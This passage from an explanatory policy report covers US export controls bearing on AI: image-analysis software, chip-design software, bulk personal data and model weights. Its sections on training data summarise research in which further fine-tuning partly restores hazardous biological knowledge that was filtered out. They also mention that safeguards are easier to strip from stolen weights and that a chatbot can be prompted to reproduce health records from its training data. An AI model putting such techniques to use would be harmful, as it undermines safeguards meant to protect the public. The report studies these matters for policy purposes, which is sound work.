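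BIS has not deleted the entry, or one for an epoxy resin whose classification expired in 2016. Outdated entries like these can mislead exporters. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, presents the control as current in an undated staff notice, *Issuance of Export Control Regulations Related to a Type of Artificial Intelligence*, and asks staff to report any software that matches it.

BIS had earlier used the 0Y521 procedure successfully for lithium targets, which are placed in nuclear reactors to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. It imposed the control in August 2016, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, accepted the American proposal to control them in June 2017. BIS made the control permanent the following April, in its *Reclassification of Targets for the Production of Tritium* (2018).

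BIS had received no public comments on the targets, which have few makers and few civilian buyers, and governments already agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous. Image-analysis software, by contrast, is sold by companies in many countries. Other governments that adopted the American control would have burdened their own companies, while competitors in China, which is not a Wassenaar member, carried on as before. Nobody can say whether Wassenaar would have accepted the proposal without the pandemic and the war.

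### A narrow definition of a changing technique

Requiring all four features kept most ordinary software outside the control, but it also let developers see what to leave out to avoid it. BIS could have closed some of these gaps by requiring fewer features. Without the normalisation requirement, a package that used data augmentation would have needed a licence, but so would many more commercial mapping products. If BIS had also dropped the word "geospatial", the rule would have covered training software for factory inspection and medical scans.

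The Internet Association (2020) complained that even the published version was too broad and covered widely available machine learning with no connection to national security. The law firm Hogan Lovells, by contrast, called the scope "highly circumscribed" in *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020). Both had a point, because the list of features was narrow but some of its words could be read broadly. BIS could have defined those words, but that would also have made it easier for developers to see how to stay outside the rule.

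The software rule also became outdated. It described one way of building an image detector, and within a few years developers had others that did not fit the description. By contrast, a lithium target made in 2016 will still match its entry in 2036, because its purpose and composition will not have changed. BIS could update the software rule each time the technique changed, but other countries would have to agree to each new version, and American officials had spent the control's entire three years trying to get the first one adopted.

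Regulators could instead define software by what it achieves, such as finding military vehicles in satellite images with a given accuracy. That definition would still apply if the technique changed, but it would also cover general-purpose models that can find such vehicles as one of many tasks. A threshold based on training compute would avoid naming a technique or a task, but it would apply regardless of the model's purpose.

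## The 2025 halt on chip-design software for China

In late May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told the three leading suppliers of chip-design software (electronic design automation, or EDA) that they needed a licence to sell it to customers in China. BIS withdrew the requirement on 2 July. Nearly every designer of advanced chips relies on these three suppliers, whereas companies in many countries could build the kind of satellite-image software covered by the 2020 rule.

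### The software and its suppliers

An engineer first describes in code what a chip should do. One EDA program turns the description into logic circuits, and another places the parts and wires them together. Others check that signals arrive on time and that a factory can make the chip. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the number of transistors in a leading chip at 50 to 200 billion, far too many to arrange by hand. It estimates that redoing a faulty design at the most advanced level costs $50 million to $100 million and delays the product by six months to a year.

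Synopsys and Cadence are American companies, and Siemens EDA is an American-based subsidiary of the German group Siemens. According to the research firm TrendForce, they held 31, 30 and 13 per cent of the world market for chip-design software in 2024. MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025) puts their combined share in China at more than 70 per cent. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025) gives nearly 70 per cent in one place and over 80 per cent in another. It also gives a share of around 90 per cent some six years earlier, so Chinese suppliers were probably gaining ground well before the halt.

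### Controls before 2025

The United States had already cut off particular Chinese customers, including the telecommunications companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019. In August 2022 BIS also restricted programs for designing gate-all-around transistors, a control that the Wassenaar governments had agreed on the previous December. The gate in these transistors, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel that the current flows through. Chipmakers are adopting the design for their most advanced products, at around 3 nanometres and below.

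Richardson and Aarne report in *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls* that the suppliers complained the rule was unclear about programs that could design both gate-all-around and older transistors. A supplier could remove the gate-all-around functions and keep selling the rest to China. Even so, Kleinhans (2022) thought in *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma?* that this narrow control would probably be enough if the only aim was to hold back Chinese chip design.

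### Forty days in 2025

The 2025 halt was much broader. BIS imposed it through is-informed letters, which reached Cadence and Siemens on 23 May and Synopsys on 29 May. According to Cadence's regulatory filing, as quoted by TipRanks, the company now needed a licence for software and technology under two existing entries on the Commerce Control List, 3D991 and 3E991, whenever a party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese military user anywhere. Most civilian customers in China could previously buy these products without a licence.

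BIS had traditionally used such letters to name particular customers, as the law firm Kirkland & Ellis noted in *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), but the 2025 letters covered every company in China. Because the market is concentrated, BIS could stop most of the foreign supply by writing to three companies, without drafting a new definition or publishing a rule.

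By 29 May, customers in China could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens's Calibre, a program that checks designs against a factory's rules, according to a source at a Chinese chip designer cited in Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025). The source said Synopsys's programs were still available. According to Kirkland & Ellis, software already installed was unaffected, but the suppliers could not provide updates, patches or other services for it.

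BIS said it imposed the halt because of the risk of military use. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) instead describes the halt as a response to Beijing's slow approval of rare-earth exports, which Washington thought broke the spirit of a trade agreement reached in Geneva. Talks in London in June did not end the halt immediately. BIS later withdrew the letters as part of a deal in which both countries eased restrictions on important technologies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025).

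The timing fits the trade explanation better, since the risk of military use can hardly have disappeared in 40 days. The law firm Miller & Chevalier sees a wider shift in this period towards using export controls as a tool of foreign policy (*BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026).

### The effect on sales

Synopsys suspended its financial forecasts on the day its letter arrived (Synopsys, 2025). In September it reported revenue of $1.74 billion for the quarter that included the halt. Revenue was up from a year earlier, partly because Synopsys had just bought Ansys, a maker of simulation software, but it was lower than analysts had expected. The shares fell by nearly 18.5 per cent after the announcement, according to Reuters.

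The weakness was in the Synopsys business that licenses ready-made circuit designs for customers to build into their own chips. Chief executive Sassine Ghazi told investors that the restrictions had "disrupted design starts in China", according to a transcript of the earnings call. He also blamed problems at one of the company's customers, a large chip manufacturer.

Synopsys's revenue in China, excluding Ansys, fell by 22 per cent over the whole financial year. Kundojjala and colleagues attribute this to tighter export restrictions and to Chinese competitors winning customers for less advanced chips. But they report that Cadence, which faced the same restrictions, did better in China in 2025 than it had forecast. The halt therefore probably explains only part of Synopsys's decline. A year later, Synopsys (2026) reported that its circuit-design business was growing again.

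Investors in Chinese suppliers reacted at once. On 29 May, shares in Primarius and Semitronix rose by 20 per cent and those in Empyrean, the largest Chinese supplier, by 14.7 per cent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact*. Semitronix and Empyrean lost some of these gains the next day. The share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may differ from the suppliers' later sales.

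### Why EDA is easier to withhold than most software

EDA suppliers mostly rent out their software with licence keys that work for a fixed period, so a customer who stops paying loses access when the key expires. Richardson and Aarne cite estimates of one to three years for a typical contract. If renewals were spread evenly, about 11 per cent of one-year licences and 4 per cent of three-year licences would have expired during the 40-day halt. Most customers' licences would have expired during a two-year halt.

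The software also depends on data from chip factories. Each factory supplies a process design kit, a set of files describing its manufacturing rules and how its transistors behave. Kundojjala and colleagues say that factories start developing these kits with the EDA suppliers two years before production. Richardson and Aarne estimate from Chinese writers' accounts that factories update the kits about once a month and generally support only the latest version. The update process also checks the customer's licence. An engineer with an old or pirated program would soon be designing for an outdated version of the factory's process, and a factory that cared about piracy would probably detect it.

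Customers cannot easily replace one program at a time. Changing the program used at an early step means repeating all the later steps. Factories also require customers to use certain programs. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, requires designs to pass checks by one such program, Calibre. Chip design has more than 40 steps, and Kleinhans found that only the three big suppliers covered all of them for every type of chip.

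These protections are weaker if the factory is in China, since a Chinese manufacturer may be glad to work with a Chinese software supplier. They have also failed to keep the software from some banned customers. Huawei produced a 7-nanometre chip in 2023, four years after the United States cut off its access. Richardson and Aarne believe Huawei used American software, and that banned companies most often get such software through intermediaries. In July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and agreed to pay $140 million in penalties and forfeitures. According to Miller & Chevalier, one of its customers was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology.

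Richardson and Aarne also question the evidence that earlier EDA controls worked, because each was imposed alongside hardware restrictions. Huawei, for example, lost access to TSMC's factories as well as to American software. They suspect that the hardware restrictions accounted for most of the effect. The 2025 halt could have been a better test of software controls, but it was too short to establish whether they work.

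### What Chinese EDA suppliers have built

In 2022, Empyrean had a complete set of tools only for analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as sound, and hoped to have one for the most advanced digital chips by 2030. Kleinhans expected Chinese companies to succeed at individual steps, but thought it highly unlikely that any would match the big three across the whole process within the decade.

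Since the halt, Empyrean has been buying companies to fill gaps in its design tools. Li's *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (2026) lists these gaps as verification, placing and wiring components, and simplifying logic circuits. Empyrean plans to buy a controlling stake in Easy-Logic, which specialises in simplifying logic circuits, for about $32.9 million, according to Li's *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps* (2026). Empyrean also says that AI agents have cut one design task from four weeks to one, according to PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026).

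Huawei has worked on the harder problem of making separate tools operate together. In November 2026 it presented a chain of Chinese EDA programs that it had tested on a real chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). The chain includes programs from Phlexing, a Hangzhou company, that calculate how signals travel through a chip's wiring and whether its power supply is reliable. Phlexing's chairman, He Qing, called it the industry's first successful integration of a domestic tool chain. The announcement is better evidence of progress than a single new program, but TechNode did not report how advanced the chip was or whether a factory had made it.

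Some Chinese suppliers are also preparing for chips with circuits stacked in layers. Huawei plans to use this design, which could improve performance without the most advanced manufacturing machines. Empyrean has released Argus, software for checking such designs, and researchers at Peking University have built a prototype design tool. Cao (2026), in *Can Huawei's breakthrough help China's chip design software firms catch US rivals?*, reports that analysts still expect American suppliers to be hard to displace.

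### CUDA and PyTorch

CUDA is the software that programmers use to run general calculations, including AI training, on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia is its only supplier and keeps much of the code private. But anyone can download CUDA for free, and a copy keeps working without a paid licence or data from a chip factory. If Nvidia blocked downloads in China, a developer could get the same files from a colleague abroad. A new generation of chips needs a new version of CUDA, so an export control would have some effect over time. However, the United States already restricts the chips, and CUDA is of little use without them.

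Chinese chipmakers need an equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software for their own hardware. Huawei's is called CANN, and in August 2025 the company said it would make the code open source. The following month the Chinese developer DeepSeek released an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, that ran on both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips at launch. Moore Threads, which makes graphics chips, offers a tool that converts CUDA programs to run on its products. These companies had reason to build such software even without a ban on CUDA, because the chip controls had already made Nvidia's hardware hard to get.

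PyTorch is even harder to withhold, because anyone may copy and change the published code. Chinese companies have developed their own libraries anyway, including Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore. In January 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu announced GLM-Image, an image generator that it had trained entirely on Huawei chips with MindSpore. Huawei also publishes an add-on that runs PyTorch on its chips, so developers can use Chinese hardware without switching libraries.

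### Cutting off a buyer

Software is easier to withhold when the buyer still needs the seller after delivery, and this matters more than how few sellers there are. CUDA has fewer suppliers than EDA but would be harder to withhold. EDA customers need new licence keys, regular updates and a factory that accepts their tools, while CUDA users mainly need new versions for new chips. PyTorch users can maintain the code themselves.

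A cut-off also helps the buyer's domestic suppliers. New EDA programs are full of faults, and developers find many of them only when engineers use the programs on real projects (TechNode, 2025). Chinese designers had little reason to put up with faulty local tools while they could buy better American ones. A ban gives local suppliers those users, though the designers' own work suffers in the meantime. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, Synopsys's managers have acknowledged that customers they cannot sell to are looking for alternatives, usually local ones.

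Fuller (2021), in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits*, argued that wider sanctions make more companies, foreign as well as Chinese, willing to help China find substitutes. The 2022 rule let designers of ordinary chips keep buying American software, but the 2025 letters threatened that access for all of them. Reinsch and Junusova, whose report received funding from the chip-equipment and chip-design software industries, also warn that controls encourage substitution, but they consider labour shortages and weak enforcement more pressing threats to American economic security.

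Nobody yet knows how much of China's progress in 2026 was due to the halt, because the American share of the market was already falling and China had been investing in chip-design software for years. A longer ban does more harm to a buyer, but even a short one encourages the buyer to find another supplier if it expects another ban. The 2025 halt ended before most licences could expire, but it gave every chip designer in China a reason to expect another. It may have helped Washington in the trade talks, but it was probably counterproductive as a way of holding back Chinese chip design.

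## The 2025 US rule on bulk personal data, and other limits on training data

The buyer of a data set gets everything on delivery, whereas a Chinese chip designer has to go back to its American software supplier for licence keys and updates. The United States has nevertheless restricted one kind of data, personal information about Americans, since 8 April 2025. The Justice Department runs the programme under emergency economic powers, outside the EAR. In *Justice Department Implements Critical National Security Program to Protect Americans' Sensitive Data* (2025), it described the restrictions as "what are effectively export controls".

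The rule's restrictions apply to six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Enforcement began on 9 July 2025, according to Proskauer's *DOJ Begins Enforcement of New Data Security Program*. Companies had until October to prepare for the audit and reporting duties, and the whole rule has applied since then, according to White & Case (2026).

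### Covered data and covered buyers

The rule sets a separate threshold for each kind of data. A company counts all the data it has provided to the same foreign party over the previous 12 months, so it cannot avoid the rule by selling in small batches.

| Data about Americans | Examples | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data | DNA sequences, genetic test results | 100 people |
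| Other human 'omic data | Large-scale measurements of proteins or RNA | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | Face images, voice prints, fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | Positions accurate to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | Test results, prescriptions, exercise logs | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | Card purchases, bank statements | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers | An advertising ID joined to an email address | 100,000 people |

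If a data set combines several kinds of data, the lowest threshold applies. The rule sets no threshold for location data from listed government sites, or for sensitive data that a seller markets as data about government staff.

The rule bans American companies from selling or licensing bulk data to a country of concern or a "covered person". Covered persons include companies based in those countries, companies at least half owned by those countries or by other covered persons, their foreign employees, and people who mainly live in those countries. The rule also bans almost any commercial deal that would give them bulk 'omic data, or blood or tissue from which someone could derive it.

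Other contracts with suppliers, employees and investors are "restricted", meaning a company may go ahead with them if it follows security requirements written by the government's cybersecurity agency. An American hospital could pay a Chinese firm to store patient records on those terms, but a DNA-testing company could not give technicians in China access to its customers' genomes at all, even in encrypted form.

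American companies may still sell bulk data to buyers in other countries, but the contract must forbid resale to a country of concern. A seller that learns of a breach of this term must report it within 14 days.

Unlike the deemed export rule, the data rule generally treats a Chinese citizen in the United States as an American. A Chinese engineer in California may therefore work on bulk health records, but the restrictions begin if the engineer moves back to Shanghai.

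Unpaid research is largely outside the rule. In one of the department's examples, an American scientist exchanges bulk 'omic data for months with a co-author in a country of concern. The rule does not apply because no money or other benefit changes hands. It would apply if the co-author's university paid for the study and required the data in return. Research is exempt if a federal grant covers it.

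Other measures close part of this gap. *Executive Order 14117* (Biden, 2024), which the rule implements, directed health and science agencies to consider withholding funds from projects that would expose such data. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health barred institutions in the six countries from its controlled-access data repositories, which hold many of the large genomic collections that researchers use.

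### Why removing names is not enough

The rule covers data "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". One reason is that a buyer can often restore the names by combining data sets. A phone's location history may contain no name, but it shows the address where the phone is most nights, and a property register may show who lives there.

Some data is revealing even if nobody identifies the people in it. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), which explains the rule, cites an investigation by *WIRED* magazine. Its journalists bought advertising data from an American broker and found 38,474 location signals from up to 189 devices inside a German air base that reportedly stores American nuclear weapons. They could map the entrances and busiest areas of such bases from the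 movements alone. The department also worries that a sample can reveal traits of a whole population, such as a common medical vulnerability.

Several commenters asked for an exemption where people agree to the sale of their data. The department refused, pointing out that export controls do not let companies decide whether to send sensitive technology to an adversary.

The rule would have had little effect on AI training if the department had exempted anonymised data. A model can learn to find tumours in scans without the patients' names, and developers often remove them before training.

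### Models trained on covered data

Several examples in the rule involve AI. In the simplest, an American company sells location records from its self-driving cars to its parent company in a country of concern, and the parent wants them for machine learning. The sale is illegal, and would be even if the parent wanted the records for another purpose, such as a traffic study.

In a second example, a face-recognition company has collected public photographs from social media and turned them into face scans. It wants to hire a project manager who lives in a country of concern. Hiring that person would be a restricted transaction because the scans count as bulk biometric data. The rule excludes data that is lawfully and widely available, so the example implies that a company can create covered data by processing public material.

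In the most important example, the American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk personal data, including health records. It sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company and other covered persons. With the right questions, a user can get the chatbot to reproduce health records from its training data. Selling subscriptions to covered persons is therefore illegal, because the subsidiary knows or should know that they could extract the records.

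The data rule avoids the EAR's difficulty with hosted access. It defines access to include the ability to view or obtain data through a cloud platform, and the Department of Justice treats access as equivalent to export. Data can therefore also be delivered through a chatbot that leaks its training data.

But the department concedes in the same example that using a chatbot does not necessarily involve access to what it learned from. Suppose an American company trains a model on a million patients' scans and tests it thoroughly to make sure that it cannot reproduce them. A hospital in Beijing could apparently buy the model and receive nearly all the medical ability that the scans made possible. The rule protects the records, and it restricts a model only as far as the model exposes them. (China's 2026 draft controls, by contrast, include limits on models trained on sensitive state data.)

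### Training as a secondary aim

One of the rule's stated aims, though a minor one, is to deny training data to rivals. In the order behind the rule, Biden warned that countries of concern could use bulk data "to fuel the creation and refinement of AI", which would help them exploit the data. Most of the order is about espionage, blackmail and the intimidation of dissidents. The Department of Justice gives similar reasons and adds a concern that genomic data could help in making biological weapons. It also quotes a congressional commission's finding that China "understands the value of data to AI".

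The rule's thresholds are better suited to preventing espionage than to restricting AI training. A hundred genomes, for example, are far too few to train a large genomic model from scratch. The exemptions matter even more for AI. The rule does not apply to "informational materials", which include publications, films, photographs and news feeds, because the emergency powers law protects trade in them. It also excludes data that does not relate to an individual. Together, these exclusions cover most of the data used to train language models, including books, news, computer code and mathematics.

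They also leave out the training data that AI companies now pay most to obtain. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that American firms are selling specialised data to Chinese laboratories. Dagher names Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor as leading companies in this business, which has grown because text from the internet no longer meets developers' needs. A set of programming problems with expert solutions contains nothing about any American's health or whereabouts, so the data rule does not restrict its sale.

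Dagher argues that the government could stop such sales under existing law. One option is the EAR, under which BIS could send is-informed letters to the main data companies, as it did to the chip-design software suppliers. BIS would first have to show that the product is software or technology. That is easy for a simulated office in which an AI agent practises tasks, because the simulation is a program. For written questions and answers, BIS would have to argue that they are information necessary to develop a particular model. Global Data Review reported that a panel of current and former technology, military and intelligence officials had earlier recommended export controls on sensitive American data that could help rivals in AI.

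### Military data sets on the control lists

The older control lists, by contrast, apply to data only if it is "required" for a listed item, regardless of whom it describes or how many people it covers. Pictures labelled for one targeting system, like those in the tank example, may meet that test, while a general collection almost certainly does not. Kolja Brockmann, who wrote the 2026 analysis for SIPRI, treats selection and labelling as evidence of a data set's purpose, but warns that this evidence does not replace the usual assessment of an export.

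The controlled part of a military data set may be very small. If the pictures or recordings are public, an exporter could send only the labels, which might fit in an email. The buyer could also add the labels itself, increasingly with the help of a general-purpose model. The control is strongest where the labels depend on secret knowledge, such as what a rival's newest submarine sounds like, and armed forces have their own reasons to guard that knowledge.

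Brockmann suggests that Wassenaar or the European Union add control list entries for sensitive uses of AI such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that would make the related training data easier to classify. Governments could also publish how they interpret "required" and "specially designed". Clearer guidance would help exporters, but it would not make general data sets subject to export controls.

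### Models that never saw the hazardous text

Even a well-defined control on training data is of little use if a model can do without the restricted data. The best evidence on whether it can comes from AI safety research, where developers have removed dangerous material from their own training data.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights). Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. For some of the models, the researchers first removed documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of suspicious terms to find candidates, and in one version of the filter they then used a smaller model to decide which ones to remove. The filtering added less than one per cent to the computation needed for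 training.

The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions about biological threats, but about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after the main training.

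Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models performed on medicine as if they had been trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, so if the trend continues, filtering should work better on larger models than on the small ones in these experiments.

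Withholding training data can therefore limit what a model is able to do, but the experiments also show that a small amount of data can threaten this result. Three hundred million tokens is roughly the text of 2,000 long books, and less than a tenth of one per cent of the data used to train the *Deep Ignorance* models. A foreign laboratory that can assemble that much specialist text can train a model on it, and a better-funded one could train for longer than the researchers did.

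The filtered models could also use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it along with the question. A model with a search engine may therefore be able to use such information without further training, if the information is online. Most scientific text is online, and the EAR do not apply to it once it is public. A developer can leave published papers out of its own training data, but its government cannot stop a foreign developer from including them.

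### Pathogen data and biological models

Filtering training data has worked less well for biological models, which learn from genetic sequences instead of text. Evo 2, an open-weight model released in 2025, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, to make the model less useful for designing a dangerous virus. At first this seemed to work, because Evo 2 predicted how mutations affect proteins from human viruses only about as well as guessing would.

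Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting sequences from viruses it had not seen. It also gained a slight ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is far from being able to design a virus. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that further training quickly restored some of the excluded knowledge, and that the original model already contained some relevant signals, presumably learned from related organisms.

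Given these findings, it is unsafe to assume that a filter that works for language models will also work for biology models. The findings do not necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the models and tests differ, and a model can infer more about a missing virus from related viruses than about a missing laboratory method from unrelated text.

Many viral genomes are already in public databases, so a control on them would come too late. Laboratory measurements that link a change in a virus to a change in its behaviour are scarcer and more expensive to produce. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026), a proposal in the journal *Science*, would leave most biological data open and restrict access to a narrow class of new data that could give models dangerous abilities. New data are a more promising target than published genomes, because officials could restrict them before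 anyone publishes them. The Justice Department's rule does not restrict these data, because its definition of human 'omic data excludes data about pathogens.

### Synthetic data

A developer that cannot get data from people or laboratories can sometimes generate it, most effectively where a computer can check the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company had an existing language model attempt problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct ones, without first showing it any solutions worked out by people. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. An export control on worked solutions would have done little to prevent this, though DeepSeek still needed the problems and a capable model to start from.

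Synthetic text can also replace some ordinary text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin et al., 2024) describes a Microsoft model trained largely on synthetic data, much of it generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The smaller model outperformed GPT-4o on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics. This approach depends on access to a strong model, which is one reason for the 2026 dispute over distillation.

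Models can deteriorate when they learn from other models' output, which is a common objection to training on synthetic data. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that rare information disappeared first when each generation of models learned from the previous one's output. But *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that adding synthetic data to the original data, instead of replacing it, prevented this collapse. A country under export controls could do the same, because it would still have its own real data and the public internet.

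Synthetic data is a poor substitute for facts that somebody has to observe. A model cannot work out where a particular American soldier slept last night, or reliably predict how an untested mutation will change a virus. It can produce plausible answers, but checking them requires the missing observations. Controls on location records and unpublished laboratory results are therefore harder to get round than controls on mathematics problems or general text.

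The market for expert-written data is somewhere in between. If Chinese laboratories pay American companies for it, as Dagher reports, they must find it better or cheaper than what they can make themselves. But they might still manage without it. China has plenty of programmers and scientists who could write similar exercises, and a ban would give Chinese data companies new customers, much as the 2025 halt did for Chinese suppliers of chip-design software.

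### Copies already abroad

The Justice Department's rule does not cover transactions completed before 8 April 2025. Any data that brokers had sold to Chinese buyers by then remains in China. So do the records of nearly half of all Americans, which Chinese military hackers stole from the credit agency Equifax, according to a 2020 US indictment. The ban on resale also can't retrieve data once it reaches China. If a European buyer breaks its contract by reselling data to a Chinese company, the buyer may face a lawsuit, but the company can keep copying the data and training on it.

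Stopping new sales of data can do some good even after years of open trade if the data goes out of date quickly. Location records, for example, lose much of their value to a spy when people move house or change jobs. But a genome stays the same for life. A set of labelled submarine recordings remains useful until the navy changes its submarines, and a model trained on them may keep working even if every copy of the recordings is destroyed. Controls on such long-lasting data have to be in place before the first sale.

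## The 2025 US control on model weights

The Justice Department's data rule restricts a trained model only if users could extract personal records from it. In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a much broader control. It required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, whatever data they were trained on.

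The control on model weights was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule's 41 pages dealt with chips, including limits on how many each country could buy. The rule also restricted exports of model weights for the first time, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

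The new entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, covered the "parameters" of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The letter E means that weights were classified as technology, which the older definitions had left unclear. The entry did not cover the code that runs a model.

Classifying weights as technology would normally have required companies to obtain deemed export licences for many foreign employees. BIS waived this requirement for permanent staff of companies based in the United States or in 18 favoured countries. A Chinese engineer at an American laboratory could therefore keep working on a controlled model.

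### Why BIS chose weights

BIS argued that weights are the hardest part of a model to replace. Companies often publish a model's architecture, and rivals can work out much of the rest. But producing the weights of a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. A country that could not buy those chips could avoid needing them by obtaining a copy of the trained weights.

BIS said in the rule that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Developers build in safeguards against such uses, but someone who has the weights can remove them more easily. BIS also stressed that a leak would be permanent, since a terrorist group that obtained one copy could keep using the model and pass it on. It saw some risk of theft even in allied countries with strong export controls, and therefore required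 a licence for every destination.

BIS chose a threshold of 10^26 partly because it thought a lower one would achieve nothing. Companies already stored the weights of smaller models around the world, and foreign developers had comparable models. BIS also said that government experts agreed the next generation of models would make dangerous activities significantly easier, but it published no test results showing that the danger rose at 10^26.

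BIS used training compute because it considered compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. This measure also helps exporters, because developers set a compute budget before training and so would know in advance whether the finished model would need a licence.

### Counting the operations

The rule illustrates the count with a single neural network layer that has three inputs and two outputs. Each input connects to each output, which makes six weights. To process one piece of data, the computer multiplies each input by the relevant weight and adds up the results, which takes two operations per weight, or 12 in all. It then works backwards to calculate how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much work, or 24 operations. The total is 36 operations, or six per weight.

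The same reasoning gives an estimate for a whole language model:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | 10^26 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 1 trillion, of which 50 billion active | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No |

The first row matches the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. The last row describes a sparse model, which sends each token through only a small part of its network, so only the parameters in that part add to the operation count. The table's two models with a trillion parameters each have weights files of the same size, but the sparse one took a twentieth of the computation to train and needed no licence.

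The count included fine-tuning and other later training, but not collecting and selecting data. If more than ten per cent of the operations went into learning from unpublished data that a single other model had generated, the developer also had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were private, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model as well.

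Suppose a company trains a closed model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a smaller model, with the larger model's private answers making up a third of the training data. The larger model is below the threshold, but the smaller one counts as at least 1.1 × 10^26 operations and needs a licence. BIS presumably wanted to stop developers from avoiding the control through distillation, but in this case the rule would have controlled only the weaker model.

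### Open models and weaker closed models

The control did not apply to open-weight models, because the EAR exclude published technology. BIS also defended this on policy grounds. Small companies and independent researchers used open models for work such as translation and safety testing, and BIS judged that these benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. It knew of no open-weight model that had reached 10^26 operations. (WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) extends this to all models, but the rule says it only of open ones.)

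If a company trained an open model further and kept the result private, the new weights were also free of the control as long as the extra training took no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the operations used to train the original model, whichever was higher. For an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the allowance would be about 5 × 10^25. The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, apparently because BIS had not reconciled its drafts.

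A second exemption covered closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS reasoned that there was no reason to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. Officials would estimate how many operations it took to train a model that matched the best open one using the most efficient published methods, and any closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. A company could use official guidance to classify its own model, or ask BIS for a ruling.

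This exemption had no effect at first, because the best open models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But it would have raised the threshold as open models improved. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence. The open model could come from any country, so a Chinese laboratory could have loosened the American control by releasing a stronger open model.

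The exemption was meant for weaker models, but whether a model qualified depended on how much compute was used to train it. A developer with better secret methods could train a model that outperformed every open one while using less compute than the limit. BIS knew such methods existed, because it wrote in the same rule that closed-weight developers had used them to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

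### Where the weights could go

The 18 favoured countries were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there or in the United States could receive controlled weights without a licence, and could store them anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo. BIS would, by default, refuse licence applications for companies based elsewhere.

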